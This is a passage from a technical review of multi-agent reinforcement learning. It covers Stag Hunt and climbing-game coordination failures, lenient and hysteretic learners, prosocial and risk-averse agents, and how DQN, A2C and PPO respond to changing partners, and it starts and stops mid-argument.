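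Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that four of their five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each specialised approach, and that other settings might have favoured the methods that did worse. Two further limits affect what the study shows about independent learning. PPO, PPG and MMD each trained a single network to play both sides, so the players shared parameters and always had the same learning rate and entropy bonus. The researchers also chose the best settings by exact exploitability, which nobody can calculate in most larger games.

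The result is still good evidence that PPO can avoid cycling in competitive games, but we can infer much less from it about games that aren't zero-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same payoff, so an agent with zero exploitability has done as well as it can expect to against a competent opponent. Two hare hunters in the Stag Hunt also have zero exploitability, but both would do better if they hunted stag together.

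## Why agents that do settle often choose the safer, poorer outcome

Learners in the Stag Hunt settle instead of circling as they do in matching pennies, because each hunter wants to match the other. But they often settle on hare, the worse of the two pure equilibria. Something similar happens in team games with a shared reward. The best outcome in both the Stag Hunt and these team games is an equilibrium, so a study that counts how often agents reach it measures cooperation and equilibrium at the same time.

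### The belief threshold

If a hunter's partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns pR + (1 − p)S on average and hunting hare earns pT + (1 − p)P. Stag is therefore the better choice when

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

P − S is fear, as defined earlier, and R − T is greed with its sign reversed. With the payoffs R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, both differences are 1 and the threshold is 1/2. In Albrecht and colleagues' version, where two hare hunters get 2 each, the threshold is 2/3.

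In a symmetric two-action game, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice against a partner equally likely to take either action. Hare is risk-dominant when the threshold is above 1/2, as in Albrecht and colleagues' version. At exactly 1/2, the two actions tie.

The threshold depends partly on payoffs that nobody receives at either equilibrium. If a lone stag hunter lost 5 points instead of getting 0, the threshold would rise from 1/2 to 6/7, even though two stag hunters would still get 4 each and two hare hunters 1 each.

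Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use the threshold to explain which outcome learners reach. In their model, each agent has a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt stag, chooses the better action given that belief, and revises it after seeing what the partner did. If both beliefs start above the threshold, both agents hunt stag, which raises both beliefs further. If both start below it, both agents take the hare and the beliefs keep falling. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule.

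Gradient ascent works in much the same way without explicit beliefs. In the game with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 1, the slope of a player's payoff with respect to its own probability of hunting stag is 2q − 1, where q is the partner's probability. If both players start at 45%, the slope is negative and both probabilities fall. With a step size of 0.05, their distance from 50% grows by a tenth at each step, and after 25 steps both players always hunt hare. If they start at 55% instead, they always hunt stag after the same number of steps.

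An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. These gradient learners end up hunting stag if their two starting probabilities of doing so average more than the threshold, and hare if they average less. With a threshold of 1/2, starting at 70% and 40% leads to stag, starting at 60% and 30% leads to hare, and each outcome's basin covers half of all possible starting points. With a threshold of 2/3, the stag basin shrinks to 2/9 of the starting points, or about 22%, and two players who each start at 50% end up hunting hare.

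Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that no outcome in the Stag Hunt has a higher payoff than hunting stag together. Remembering earlier rounds therefore doesn't add a better equilibrium, although it can in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The difficulty is getting agents to hunt stag together from a typical starting point.

### Relative overgeneralisation in the climbing game

Agents that share a reward have no conflict of interest, but they still face this difficulty. The standard example is the climbing game, which *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) used to study Q-learning. Each player has three actions, and both players receive the reward shown in the table for the pair of actions they choose.

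| Row player's action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C | Average against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

The payoff of 11 is the best outcome for both players. But early in training, when the partner is still choosing at random, A has the worst average payoff for the row player and C the best. C is also best for the column player, averaging 3.67. A learner that estimates each action's value by averaging over its partner's exploration therefore drops A before the partner has learned to play it. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation, where agents prefer a worse outcome because its actions do better when paired with arbitrary actions by the others.

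In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, two Q-learners explored almost at random at first, then less over time. They first settled on C, for a reward of 5. This isn't an equilibrium, because the row player can get 6 by switching to B, which it eventually did. The column player then switched to B as well, raising the reward to 7, and they stayed there. To get from 7 to 11, both would have had to switch to A at the same time, since a player who switches alone gets −30.

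The climbing game also has a belief threshold. If the partner plays A with probability p and otherwise chooses equally between B and C, A is the best choice for the row player when p is above about 61%, and for the column player when p is above about 65%. A random partner plays A only 33% of the time. Once the players have found the payoff of 11, it is quite stable, because A remains the better choice for both even if each picks a random action half the time.

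Claus and Boutilier argue that Q-learners will eventually reach some equilibrium in a repeated team game if they keep trying every action while exploring less and less. But it may not be the best equilibrium, and reaching it may take very long in a complicated game, because agents escape bad outcomes more slowly as they explore less. In a simpler coordination game, agents that could see each other's actions coordinated only slightly faster than independent learners, because they still averaged over what their partner was likely to do.

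The size of the penalty for miscoordination also matters. In another of their games, the players get 10 if both choose their first action or both choose their third, a penalty k if one chooses the first and the other the third, 2 if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. Against a partner who chooses at random, the second action has the highest average payoff when k is below −8. In 100 trials at each penalty, the learners reached a payoff of 10 less often as the penalty grew, and with k = −100 they were almost certain to end up with 2.

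Wei and Luke (2016) note in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* that a team game needs at least three actions per player for random partners to mislead both players in this way. To see why, let the rewards in a two-action game be a and b in the first row and c and d in the second. The row player prefers its second action on average if a + b < c + d, and the column player does if a + c < b + d. Adding the two inequalities gives a < d, so if both players prefer their second actions, that pair gives a higher reward than the pair of first actions. This restriction doesn't apply to the Stag Hunt because its players don't share a reward. A lone stag hunter gets 0 while the partner gets 3.

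Additional actions make the problem worse. *Deep Maximum Q-Learning* (Dam, 2022) gives an example with two hunters standing next to their prey. Each can move left, move right, wait or try to catch it. They share a reward r if both try, and a penalty if only one does. Against a random partner, trying to catch the prey looks worse than waiting once the penalty exceeds half of r. If the hunters can also move up and down, this threshold falls to a quarter of r, because a random partner is less likely to try to catch it too.

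### Learning rules that give less weight to low rewards

One solution is optimistic Q-learning, also called distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000. The agent judges an action by the best reward it has produced instead of the average, so it raises its estimate when a reward beats the previous best and never lowers it. In the climbing game, the row player's estimates become 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, so it chooses A. The agent also keeps its current action until another one has a strictly higher estimate, which prevents two agents from choosing actions that belong to different, equally good equilibria.

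Optimistic learning fails when rewards are random, because the highest reward may be luck. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) describes a version of the climbing game in which playing B together pays either 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimistic learner remembers the 14 and prefers B to A.

Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise. It lowers estimates as well as raising them, but with a smaller learning rate β for decreases than the rate α for increases. When a reward is 14 or 0 with equal probability, the estimate Q settles, on average, where increases and decreases balance:

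α(14 − Q) = βQ, so Q = 14 / (1 + β/α).

With β at a tenth of α, the estimate is about 12.7, still well above the true average of 7. A larger β would reduce this error but make the agent less forgiving of its partner's exploration. In the original climbing game against a random partner, A gets the highest estimate for both players only if β is less than a seventh of α. With any ratio that small, an agent values the random 14-or-0 reward at more than 12, above the 11 for playing A together.

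In lenient Q-learning, the agent ignores most low rewards at first, while its partner is still exploring, and later averages all rewards. A little leniency is sometimes enough. If each action is judged by the best of three tries against a random partner, the row player's actions are worth 6.63, 5.37 and 3.52 on average, so it would choose A, and so would the column player. Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, modelled this kind of learning with differential equations and mapped the basins of attraction of good and bad outcomes in two coordination games.

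In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature T that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% every time the agent takes that action. If a reward would lower the agent's estimate of the action's value, the agent ignores it with probability e^(−1/(θT)), where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. At θ = 1, the agent ignores 98% of such rewards at first, 37% after about 780 tries of the action and almost none after about 1,240.

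The right schedule depends on the game. When Wei and Luke tuned θ separately for each version of the climbing game, they chose 10 million for fixed rewards, 1,000 when some rewards were random and 10 when all of them were. An agent that doesn't know how random its rewards are can't tell which value to use. In their comparison of seven algorithms, optimistic Q-learning ranked first or joint first with fixed rewards but lost its lead when rewards were random. Lenient learning ranked first or joint first when all rewards were random, though no algorithm completely solved that version. Ordinary Q-learning ranked near the bottom in all three versions.

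### The climbing game with deep networks

Palmer and colleagues built a gridworld version of the climbing game to test whether these methods also work with deep networks. Two firefighter agents each pick up an explosive device, a fire extinguisher or a fire blanket, then walk to a fire, where they receive a shared reward. The reward is 0.8 for two explosive devices, 0.6 for two extinguishers and 0.4 for two blankets, but −1 for an explosive device and an extinguisher. Agents can't change their equipment after picking it up. In one layout they can watch each other choose, while in the other they choose in separate rooms, so neither can see the other's choice, as in the original game.

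The agents used variants of DQN, with 30 training runs per setting. With fixed rewards, lenient agents and the more optimistic hysteretic agents (β/α = 0.5) mostly learned to take explosives. Hysteretic agents with a ratio of 0.9, which learn almost as quickly from low rewards as from high ones, shifted towards choosing blankets. When two extinguishers gave a reward of 1 in 60% of cases and 0 otherwise, the 0.5-ratio hysteretic agents chose extinguishers more often, even though the average reward was unchanged.

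Lenient agents coped better with random rewards. However, they struggled in separate rooms when every reward was random, and had limited success when randomly moving civilians blocked their paths. Deep lenient agents must lower a separate temperature for each combination of observation and action, and a gridworld has very many of these combinations. If the temperatures fall slowly, the agents still haven't settled after 10,000 episodes. If they fall quickly, the agents start averaging while their partners are still making mistakes, and relative overgeneralisation returns.

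Palmer and colleagues' method, negative update intervals, tries to distinguish bad luck from bad coordination. For each type of equipment, the agent keeps a range of total rewards it considers normal for a well-coordinated episode. The lower end of the range starts at the highest total seen so far and moves down gradually, but only after episodes that come close to that maximum. The agent leaves an episode out of its replay buffer if the total falls below the range or is unusually low compared with recent results for the same equipment. This way, it can average over ordinary luck without including its partner's mistakes.

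These agents mostly learned to take explosives in both layouts, with fixed and random rewards, though a couple of runs went wrong when the agents chose in separate rooms and all rewards were random. But the method relies on miscoordination earning a lower reward than the unluckiest well-coordinated episode. If their rewards overlap, the range can't be used to distinguish miscoordination from bad luck. The method also needs a label for the high-level choice in each episode. The researchers got these labels from the equipment each agent carried, but most tasks don't provide them.

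In most settings, agents did better when they could watch each other choose, because one could wait and match the other's equipment. Waiting turns a simultaneous choice into a sequential one, so the second agent no longer has to guess.

### Agents that also value their partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer left the learning rule alone and changed the reward. Their prosocial agent gives weight 1 − w to its own reward and w to its partner's. In the Stag Hunt, its belief threshold becomes

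((P − S) − w(T − S)) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

For the payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 1 this is (1 − 3w)/2, which reaches zero at w = 1/3. An agent that weights both rewards equally (w = 1/2) therefore hunts stag whatever it expects its partner to do. If the partner hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 4 to this agent and taking the hare is worth 1.5, the average of 3 and 0. If the partner takes the hare, hunting stag is worth 1.5 and also taking the hare is worth 1. Making just one agent prosocial raises both agents' own rewards, because a selfish partner that learns from experience then finds that hunting stag earns it 4 and taking the hare only 3, so it hunts stag too.

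Prosociality guarantees less in the game the researchers simulated, where two stag hunters get 2 points each and a hare is always worth 1. Weighting both players' rewards equally only halves the threshold, which is how likely a partner must be to hunt stag before hunting stag is the better choice. If a lone stag hunter loses 4 points, for example, the threshold falls from 5/6 to 5/12, so more starting points lead to stag but some still lead to hare. Consistent with this, selfish policy-gradient learners did badly in the simulations when hunting stag alone was heavily penalized. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, but neither guaranteed a good outcome.

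With five agents, the effect depended on who interacted with whom. Making only the central agent of a star-shaped network prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted stag, but one prosocial agent had little influence in a network where everyone played everyone. Even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly in a "weak-link" game, where each player chose an effort level and the lowest effort determined how well the project went. A likely reason is that working harder than the least active player leaves a player worse off without helping anyone else.

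Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained neural networks in games that take many steps. In Harvest, an agent can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both agents 2. Making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest, because even random movement often leads agents to mature plants. It helped little in a gridworld Stag Hunt where the stag chased the nearest agent. Early in training, the chased agent usually met the stag alone and lost points, so even a prosocial agent learned to avoid it. In a version where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it, because random movement rarely brought them to it together. The size of a basin therefore depends on the payoffs and on how easily agents can find the good outcome by chance.

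Prosociality changes an agent's goal rather than how it learns. Two agents that each weight both agents' rewards equally are maximising the same quantity, so they are playing a team game instead of the Stag Hunt. Their success shows that the team game is easier, but it doesn't show that independent learners can solve the Stag Hunt. Prosociality can still be useful to a designer who judges an agent by its original reward, because in a Stag Hunt a prosocial agent can earn more of that reward than a selfish one.

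That benefit depends on the game and the partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent. In any game, a partner that doesn't adapt may leave the agent cooperating alone. Prosociality changes nothing in the climbing game, because both players already receive the same reward and any weighted average of the two equals that reward.

### Risk-averse agents

The agents so far have been risk-neutral. They take the hare because their partner seems unlikely to hunt stag, not because they dislike uncertain rewards. In March 2026, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues studied risk-averse agents in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Two agents moved around a 9 by 9 grid, collected stag or hare tokens and then interacted. Two stags paid 4 each, a hare always paid its holder 2, and a lone stag paid nothing. With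 these payoffs, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between stag and hare when its partner has a 1/2 chance of playing stag, so even slight risk aversion should make it choose hare at that point.

We can calculate by how much for a single interaction. One measure of risk that the paper uses values an uncertain reward x at −(1/a) ln E[e^(−ax)], where E is the average over outcomes and a larger a means more aversion to risk. A hare is worth 2 for certain, and the stag is worth more than that only if the partner brings one with probability above

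1 / (1 + e^(−2a)).

Risk aversion raises the belief threshold from 50% for a risk-neutral agent to 73% at a = 0.5 and 88% at a = 1, even though the payoffs stay the same.

The experimental results were consistent with this. The most risk-averse pairs settled on hares, with a combined return of about 20 per episode, while pairs with little risk aversion settled on stags and earned about 60. Agents trained with two comparison methods without risk aversion also settled on stags. However, Gonzales and colleagues trained each setting with only one random seed, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. Their algorithm also isn't independent learning, because it calculates an equilibrium for both agents together at every step. The experiment therefore shows that risk aversion can lead agents to settle on hares, but not that it explains why independent learners do.

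One advantage of choosing hare was that a pair's return depended less on both partners following their trained policies. When the researchers made a partner deviate from its policy at test time, hare-hunting pairs kept most of their return, while stag-hunting pairs lost a large share of theirs. But these losses are relative to what each pair earned before the disruption, so a stag-hunting pair that starts at 60 can lose two-thirds of its return and still earn as much as an undisturbed hare-hunting pair.

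## How DQN, A2C and PPO respond to a partner that is changing

Two hare hunters can switch to stag only if each learns that the other has become more willing to hunt stag. An agent detects this change sooner if its training data is recent, and its update rule affects how soon it then changes its own behaviour. DQN, A2C and PPO differ in the age of their training data, their update rules and how they explore. Each agent's exploration also affects the others because it is part of their environment. The multi-agent experiments described here measured team reward or how often agents cooperated, not whether they reached a Nash equilibrium.

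### The three update rules

For DQN, write Q(s, a; θ) for the network's estimate of the long-run reward of action a in state s, where θ stands for the network's weights. Each transition in the replay buffer records a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. DQN draws a random batch of transitions and calculates a target for each:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

The maximum is over the next actions a′, and θ⁻ is the older copy of the weights. DQN then adjusts θ to reduce the loss, which is the average over the batch of

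(y − Q(s, a; θ))².

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced DQN in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a buffer of a million video frames. They gave three reasons for the buffer: each transition can contribute to many updates, random sampling breaks up the correlations between consecutive transitions, and the data average over many past versions of the agent's behaviour. When other agents are learning too, the data also average over past versions of those agents' behaviour.

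In A2C, the actor's policy π(a | s; θ) gives the probability of each action, and the critic's V(s) estimates the expected return from state s. After k steps starting in state s₀, A2C estimates the advantage of the first action as

A = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ) − V(s₀).

This is the reward the agent collected, plus the critic's estimate of what will follow, minus what the critic expected at the start. A2C then moves the actor's weights in the direction

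A ∇ log π(a | s; θ),

averaged over the batch. Here ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises the log-probability of action a fastest.

A2C comes from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016), which replaced the replay buffer with many copies of the environment running in parallel. The copies provide varied data without reusing old data. When several agents learn at once, each meets its partner in many situations, but always under the partner's current policy.

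PPO compares the new policy with the one that collected the batch. For each action taken, it calculates the ratio

ρ = π(a | s; θ) / π(a | s; θ_old)

and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A).

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, an action with a positive advantage adds nothing more to the objective once it has become 20% more likely, and neither does an action with a negative advantage once it has become 20% less likely. The minimum ensures that a change in the wrong direction still counts in full.

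*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robots. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty. Each robot learned alone, so the test did not measure how PPO responds to a partner that is changing.

### Stale data after a partner changes

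Take the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 1, in which stag is the better choice if the partner hunts it more than half the time. Suppose the partner has hunted stag in 20% of rounds for long enough to fill a DQN agent's buffer of 100,000 steps, and then switches to 80%. After n new steps, the average rate in the buffer is

0.2 + 0.6 × n/100,000.

After 10,000 steps, the partner's average rate of playing stag across the buffer is only 0.26. An agent that learns from the whole buffer would value stag at 4 × 0.26 = 1.04 and hare at 1 + 2 × 0.26 = 1.52, although they are now worth 3.2 and 2.6. The agent keeps preferring hare until the average passes 0.5, which takes 50,000 steps. This assumes that the agent samples the buffer uniformly, that its own mix of actions stays the same and that one round doesn't affect the next.

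The delay could also prevent the agents from cooperating. While the DQN agent is still mostly catching hares, the partner usually hunts stag alone and earns nothing. A partner that is also learning may go back to hares long before the 50,000 steps are over.

A fresh PPO or A2C batch shows a rate of about 0.8 at once, but the agent still has to change its policy. Suppose it hunts stag 10% of the time. In this game, PPO's clipped objective with ε = 0.2 is highest when that probability rises by a fifth, to 12%. If each batch moves the policy that far, the agent needs nine batches to pass 50%. At 2,048 steps per batch, that takes about 18,000 steps, which is still much faster than DQN.

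A2C has no such limit, so its speed depends on the learning rate and on how often the agent tries stag. A2C usually updates after five steps, and 59% of these five-step runs contain no attempt at stag, which is one reason to run many copies of the game. The critic's estimate is also out of date at first, at about 1.34 points per round, so both actions score above it. But this error is the same for both actions, so on average the update still makes stag more likely.

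Averaging over old behaviour can also help, because agents that respond only to each other's latest move may cycle, as in matching pennies. Old data do the most harm when a partner's behaviour has changed permanently.

### Remedies for stale data

Early work on deep multi-agent learning avoided the problem by using only recent data or switching off replay. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) cites Leibo and colleagues' experiments as an example of short buffers, but by default those buffers were as large as the one in the example above. Whether a buffer is short depends on how quickly the partners change.

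Importance sampling was one of two ways Foerster and colleagues tried to keep using old data. It weights each transition by the probability that the partners would take the same actions now, divided by the probability when the agent stored it. In the Stag Hunt example, an old round in which the partner hunted stag gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one in which it took the hare gets 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. With these weights, stag rounds make up 80% of the old data, which matches the partner's current rate.

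The weights can vary widely, so a few transitions may dominate training. Foerster and colleagues therefore capped them at 2, which in this example would bring the old data only to 67%. The method also requires the partners' action probabilities, so the agents are no longer fully independent.

Their other remedy was to label each transition with a "fingerprint" made up of the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time. The network receives the label as an extra input, so it can learn that stag was a poor choice early in training but is a good one now. This works if the partners change on the same schedule as the agent, which a designer can arrange when training a whole team but can't guarantee when the agent meets strangers.

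Foerster and colleagues tested both remedies in StarCraft battles of three against three and five against five, with a separate agent controlling each soldier on one side. The agents did worst without replay, and even unlabelled old data helped. Without old data, the networks overfitted to the agents' current behaviour once exploration became rare. Fingerprints helped a great deal when the network had no memory, while importance sampling helped only slightly, and combining them did not help further. Recurrent networks needed fingerprints less, because they could partly infer the stage of training from earlier events in the episode.

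*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another approach, concurrent replay, in which all agents train on experience from the same periods. Their data then come from the same joint behaviour, even if that behaviour is out of date.

Fingerprints are still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends storing the iteration, exploration rate or policy version with each transition as a fingerprint. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes a newer method that estimates how much the environment has changed and adjusts how often the agent samples each transition. It improved performance by about 12% over earlier replay methods, but the tests used simulated robots in changing environments and didn't include other learners.

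Another option is to avoid the replay buffer, as PPO does. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) presents PQN, a version of Q-learning with no buffer or target network. PQN collects fresh data from many parallel environments and stabilises training by normalising the network's internal activations. It was competitive with a specialised team method on StarCraft-like tasks, so value-based learning with deep networks doesn't have to rely on stale data.

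Large buffers are still in use, however. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agents train from a common buffer of 100,000 transitions, each labelled with the agent's identity but not the stage of training.

### Why greedy policies can't hold a mixed equilibrium

Once DQN stops exploring, it plays a single action in each situation. It can therefore reach equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but not in matching pennies, where the only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that players randomise. At a mixed equilibrium, every action a player uses has the same value, because otherwise the player would gain by dropping the worse ones. In Chicken, for example, both actions earn 2 on average when the other driver swerves half the time. If a DQN driver estimates their values at 2.01 and 1.99, this error makes it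 choose the same action every time.

More accurate estimates of the action values wouldn't help, because the two values are equal at equilibrium and an agent can't work out the right probabilities from a tie. In ordinary matching pennies, both actions are worth 0 to player 1, who should show heads half the time. In the version with the 3-point prize, both are worth 1/3, and player 1 should show heads a third of the time.

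Exploration makes the agent's play random, but usually in the wrong proportions. With two actions and a 10% exploration rate, DQN takes its preferred action 95% of the time. Softmax exploration favors higher-valued actions and plays 50:50 when the two values tie, which matches the equilibrium in the ordinary game but not in the game with the larger prize. A DQN agent's play may also average out near the equilibrium mix as it switches between actions during training, but an opponent could still exploit whichever action it currently prefers.

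A2C and PPO can represent any mix of actions, but they may still fail to reach the right mix or stay at it, as the spiral in matching pennies showed.

### What clipping guarantees when everyone updates

For a single learner, the theory behind PPO shows that a sufficiently small policy change improves the return if the estimated gain is positive. PPO only approximately limits the size of the change, because clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio of new to old action probabilities outside a set range but doesn't prevent it. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) reports ratios in StarCraft experiments above 1.2 with ε = 0.1 and as high as 1.6 with ε = 0.3. The ratios spread further with more passes over each batch.

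When several agents update at once, the single-learner result no longer applies, even if they share a reward. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose a number and both receive the product as their reward. Agent 1's choices average −0.25 and agent 2's average 0.25, so their expected reward is −0.0625. Agent 1 can improve it by choosing higher numbers, because agent 2's average is positive, and agent 2 can improve it by choosing lower numbers, because agent 1's average is negative.

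In this example, the limit on policy change allows each average to move by 1. If only agent 1 moves, to 0.75, the expected reward rises to about 0.19. If both agents move at once, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.56. Either agent's change would have raised the reward if its partner had stayed the same.

Kuba and colleagues solve this by updating the agents one after another, with each taking the earlier changes into account. After agent 1 has moved to 0.75, agent 2 should move up to 1.25, which gives an expected reward of 0.94. They prove that an idealised version of this procedure never lowers a team's return. But the agents must coordinate their updates during training, which independent learners don't do.

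Smaller simultaneous steps can also work. In the same game, the expected reward rises if both agents move by less than 0.5. Sun and colleagues develop this idea for teams of N agents, with a bound on how much the expected return J can change when all of them update:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ [Σ Uⱼ − 2Nγξα/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

Here Uⱼ is the estimated gain from agent j's change, ξ is the largest possible size of an advantage, and α adds up how far all the agents' action probabilities have moved. To limit α, each agent's clipping range has to shrink as the team grows, because small changes by many agents compound. If ten agents each make their part of a joint action 20% more likely, the joint action becomes about six times as likely.

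The bound limits how much a joint update can reduce the return, but at normal discount factors it can't guarantee the steady improvement that Sun and colleagues describe. The gains Uⱼ can't add up to more than 2ξα, so the bracket can be positive only if Nγ is less than 1 − γ. For two agents, that requires γ below 1/3, whereas experiments commonly use 0.99.

Their experiments still support smaller clipping ranges for larger teams. On four StarCraft maps, agents improved steadily with ε = 0.1 but soon stopped improving with 0.5 and 1.0, especially in large teams. They suggest values such as 0.03 to 0.08 for teams of 10 to 27. A range of 0.01 was too small for teams of 5 and 8, and their policies barely changed. The agents all shared a reward and a network, so the results don't show how clipping affects agents with conflicting interests.

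A2C has no clipping because it uses each batch for only one update. The new and old policies are still identical when it calculates that update, so every ratio is 1. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022), in *A2C is a special case of PPO*, prove that PPO's gradient then equals A2C's. They confirmed this by matching the remaining settings and training both on a pole-balancing task for 3,000 steps, which produced identical networks.

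A2C typically updates after 5 steps in each copy of the environment, and PPO after 128 or 2,048. In the time PPO takes to collect 2,048 steps, A2C makes about 410 updates, each on data from the partner's latest policy. PPO then makes many updates on a single batch, which goes out of date when its partner next updates. If A2C and PPO agents behave differently in a game, clipping may not be the reason, because the batch length, the number of passes over each batch and even the optimiser usually differ too.

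### Exploration as a cause of failure

Some joint plans work only if every agent completes every step. If two agents follow a ten-step plan and each strays from it with probability 0.08 per step, both complete it with probability 0.92²⁰, or about 19%. Halving the probability of straying raises this to 44%. A DQN agent that chooses at random among six actions 10% of the time strays with probability of about 0.083 per step, and the original DQN used that 10% exploration rate for most of its training.

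Suppose the plan gives a reward of 10 if both agents complete it and nothing otherwise, while a safe alternative gives 3. The plan is better once the agents stop exploring, but while they explore, attempting it earns an average of only about 1.9.

DQN's target assumes that the agent will take the best action from the next step onwards, so only the partner's mistakes reduce its estimate. The partner completes its half 43% of the time, so DQN values the plan at about 4.3, more than the safe option. A2C's critic estimates the return under the agent's current policy, including its randomness, so it values the plan at about 2. An A2C agent may therefore give up the plan before its policy becomes consistent enough to complete it. A large entropy bonus makes this more likely by keeping the policy random. The same bonus stabilises play in matching pennies, so the best amount of randomness depends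 on the game.

### Exploration and cooperation among 900 agents

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a 30 by 30 grid whose opposite edges connect. In each round, every agent chose to cooperate or defect and played that action in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of its four neighbours. Its reward was the average of the four payoffs. The payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1 + D for defecting against a cooperator and −D for cooperating with a defector. Greed and fear were therefore both equal to D, which ranged from 0.10 to 0.40.

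All 900 agents shared one DQN, which trained on a common buffer of their experience. The network took five bits as input, the last actions of the agent and its four neighbours. Agents explored by softmax, with a temperature that fell steadily over 95,000 training steps. Higher temperatures make choices more random, so Weng and Lee measured exploration by the average temperature over the first half of training. After training ended, they recorded the share of cooperative actions over 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.1 and averaged it over 30 runs.

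At low exploration, cooperation stayed high even when the payoffs favoured defection. It fell smoothly as exploration or D increased, and the largest D at which agents cooperated more than 55% of the time shrank steadily with more exploration. The pattern was similar with larger grids and with different network sizes, buffer sizes, discount factors, loss functions and optimisers.

With D at 0.25, the average gap between the network's estimated values for the two actions also shrank towards zero as exploration increased, while the values themselves stayed within a stable range. Weng and Lee take this as evidence that training had converged on a poor solution rather than broken down. They conclude that the failure is "representational, not algorithmic", meaning one network can't represent what so many agents in different situations need while they all explore.

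To test this, Weng and Lee randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own DQN. As exploration increased, the largest D that met the cooperation standard fell at first, then partly recovered at high exploration. Splitting the network made cooperation less sensitive to strong exploration, but the agents cooperated so much less overall that Weng and Lee lowered the standard from 55% to 15%. Grouping may also have changed the age of the data. With 900 agents, the buffer of 90,000 transitions covers only the last 100 steps. If each group kept its own buffer of that size, it covered the last 1,000 steps.

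Weng and Lee also added information about training to the network's input. Adding the current temperature helped a little at low and moderate exploration but reduced cooperation when exploration was strong. Adding training progress helped a lot, but only over a narrow range. With both signals, cooperation rose slightly as exploration increased, instead of falling.

The two signals resemble Foerster and colleagues' fingerprint, but they probably work differently here. The temperature hardly changes within 100 steps, so there is little outdated data for the signals to identify. They may instead let the network learn different behaviour for different stages of training. DQN's target network may be a bigger source of delay, because it was a copy up to 2,000 steps old, and Weng and Lee didn't report changing how often it was updated.

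The shape of the interaction graph mattered less than the paper's abstract suggests. When every agent had exactly four neighbours, random graphs, modular graphs and the grid gave nearly identical cooperation curves, although the abstract reports that random networks eliminate cooperation. Only the small-world graph, which usually combines local links with a few long-range ones, kept cooperation low at every level of exploration.

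The long-range links, which Weng and Lee give as the cause, can't be the whole explanation for this, because a random graph has even more of them. In a small-world graph, some agents often have more than four neighbours and others fewer, which might be a problem for a neural network whose input has room for exactly four.

Weng and Lee tested only DQN, always with some sharing, so they can't separate the effect of the shared network from that of the algorithm. Separating them would require giving each agent its own DQN, or training the same shared network with PPO or A2C. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that the algorithm isn't to blame for the failure. The agents cooperated when they explored less, and exploration is part of the algorithm.

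Limited network capacity is also an unlikely cause. Five bits can describe only 32 situations, so with two actions in each, the network needs to store just 64 values. Its 96 hidden units are enough for that, and larger networks showed the same decline. The added signals helped by supplying missing information, which fits the paper's other explanation, that agents can't observe how far training has progressed.

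Incentives may explain much of the result as well. Weng and Lee argue that incentives can't be the cause because cooperation fell even when payoffs stayed the same. But exploration changes what cooperation earns. Suppose that cooperating now makes each neighbour more likely to cooperate in the next round, by an amount d. Cooperating costs D immediately, and a neighbour's cooperation is worth 1 + D. Ignoring later rounds, cooperation pays only if

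d > D / (γ(1 + D)).

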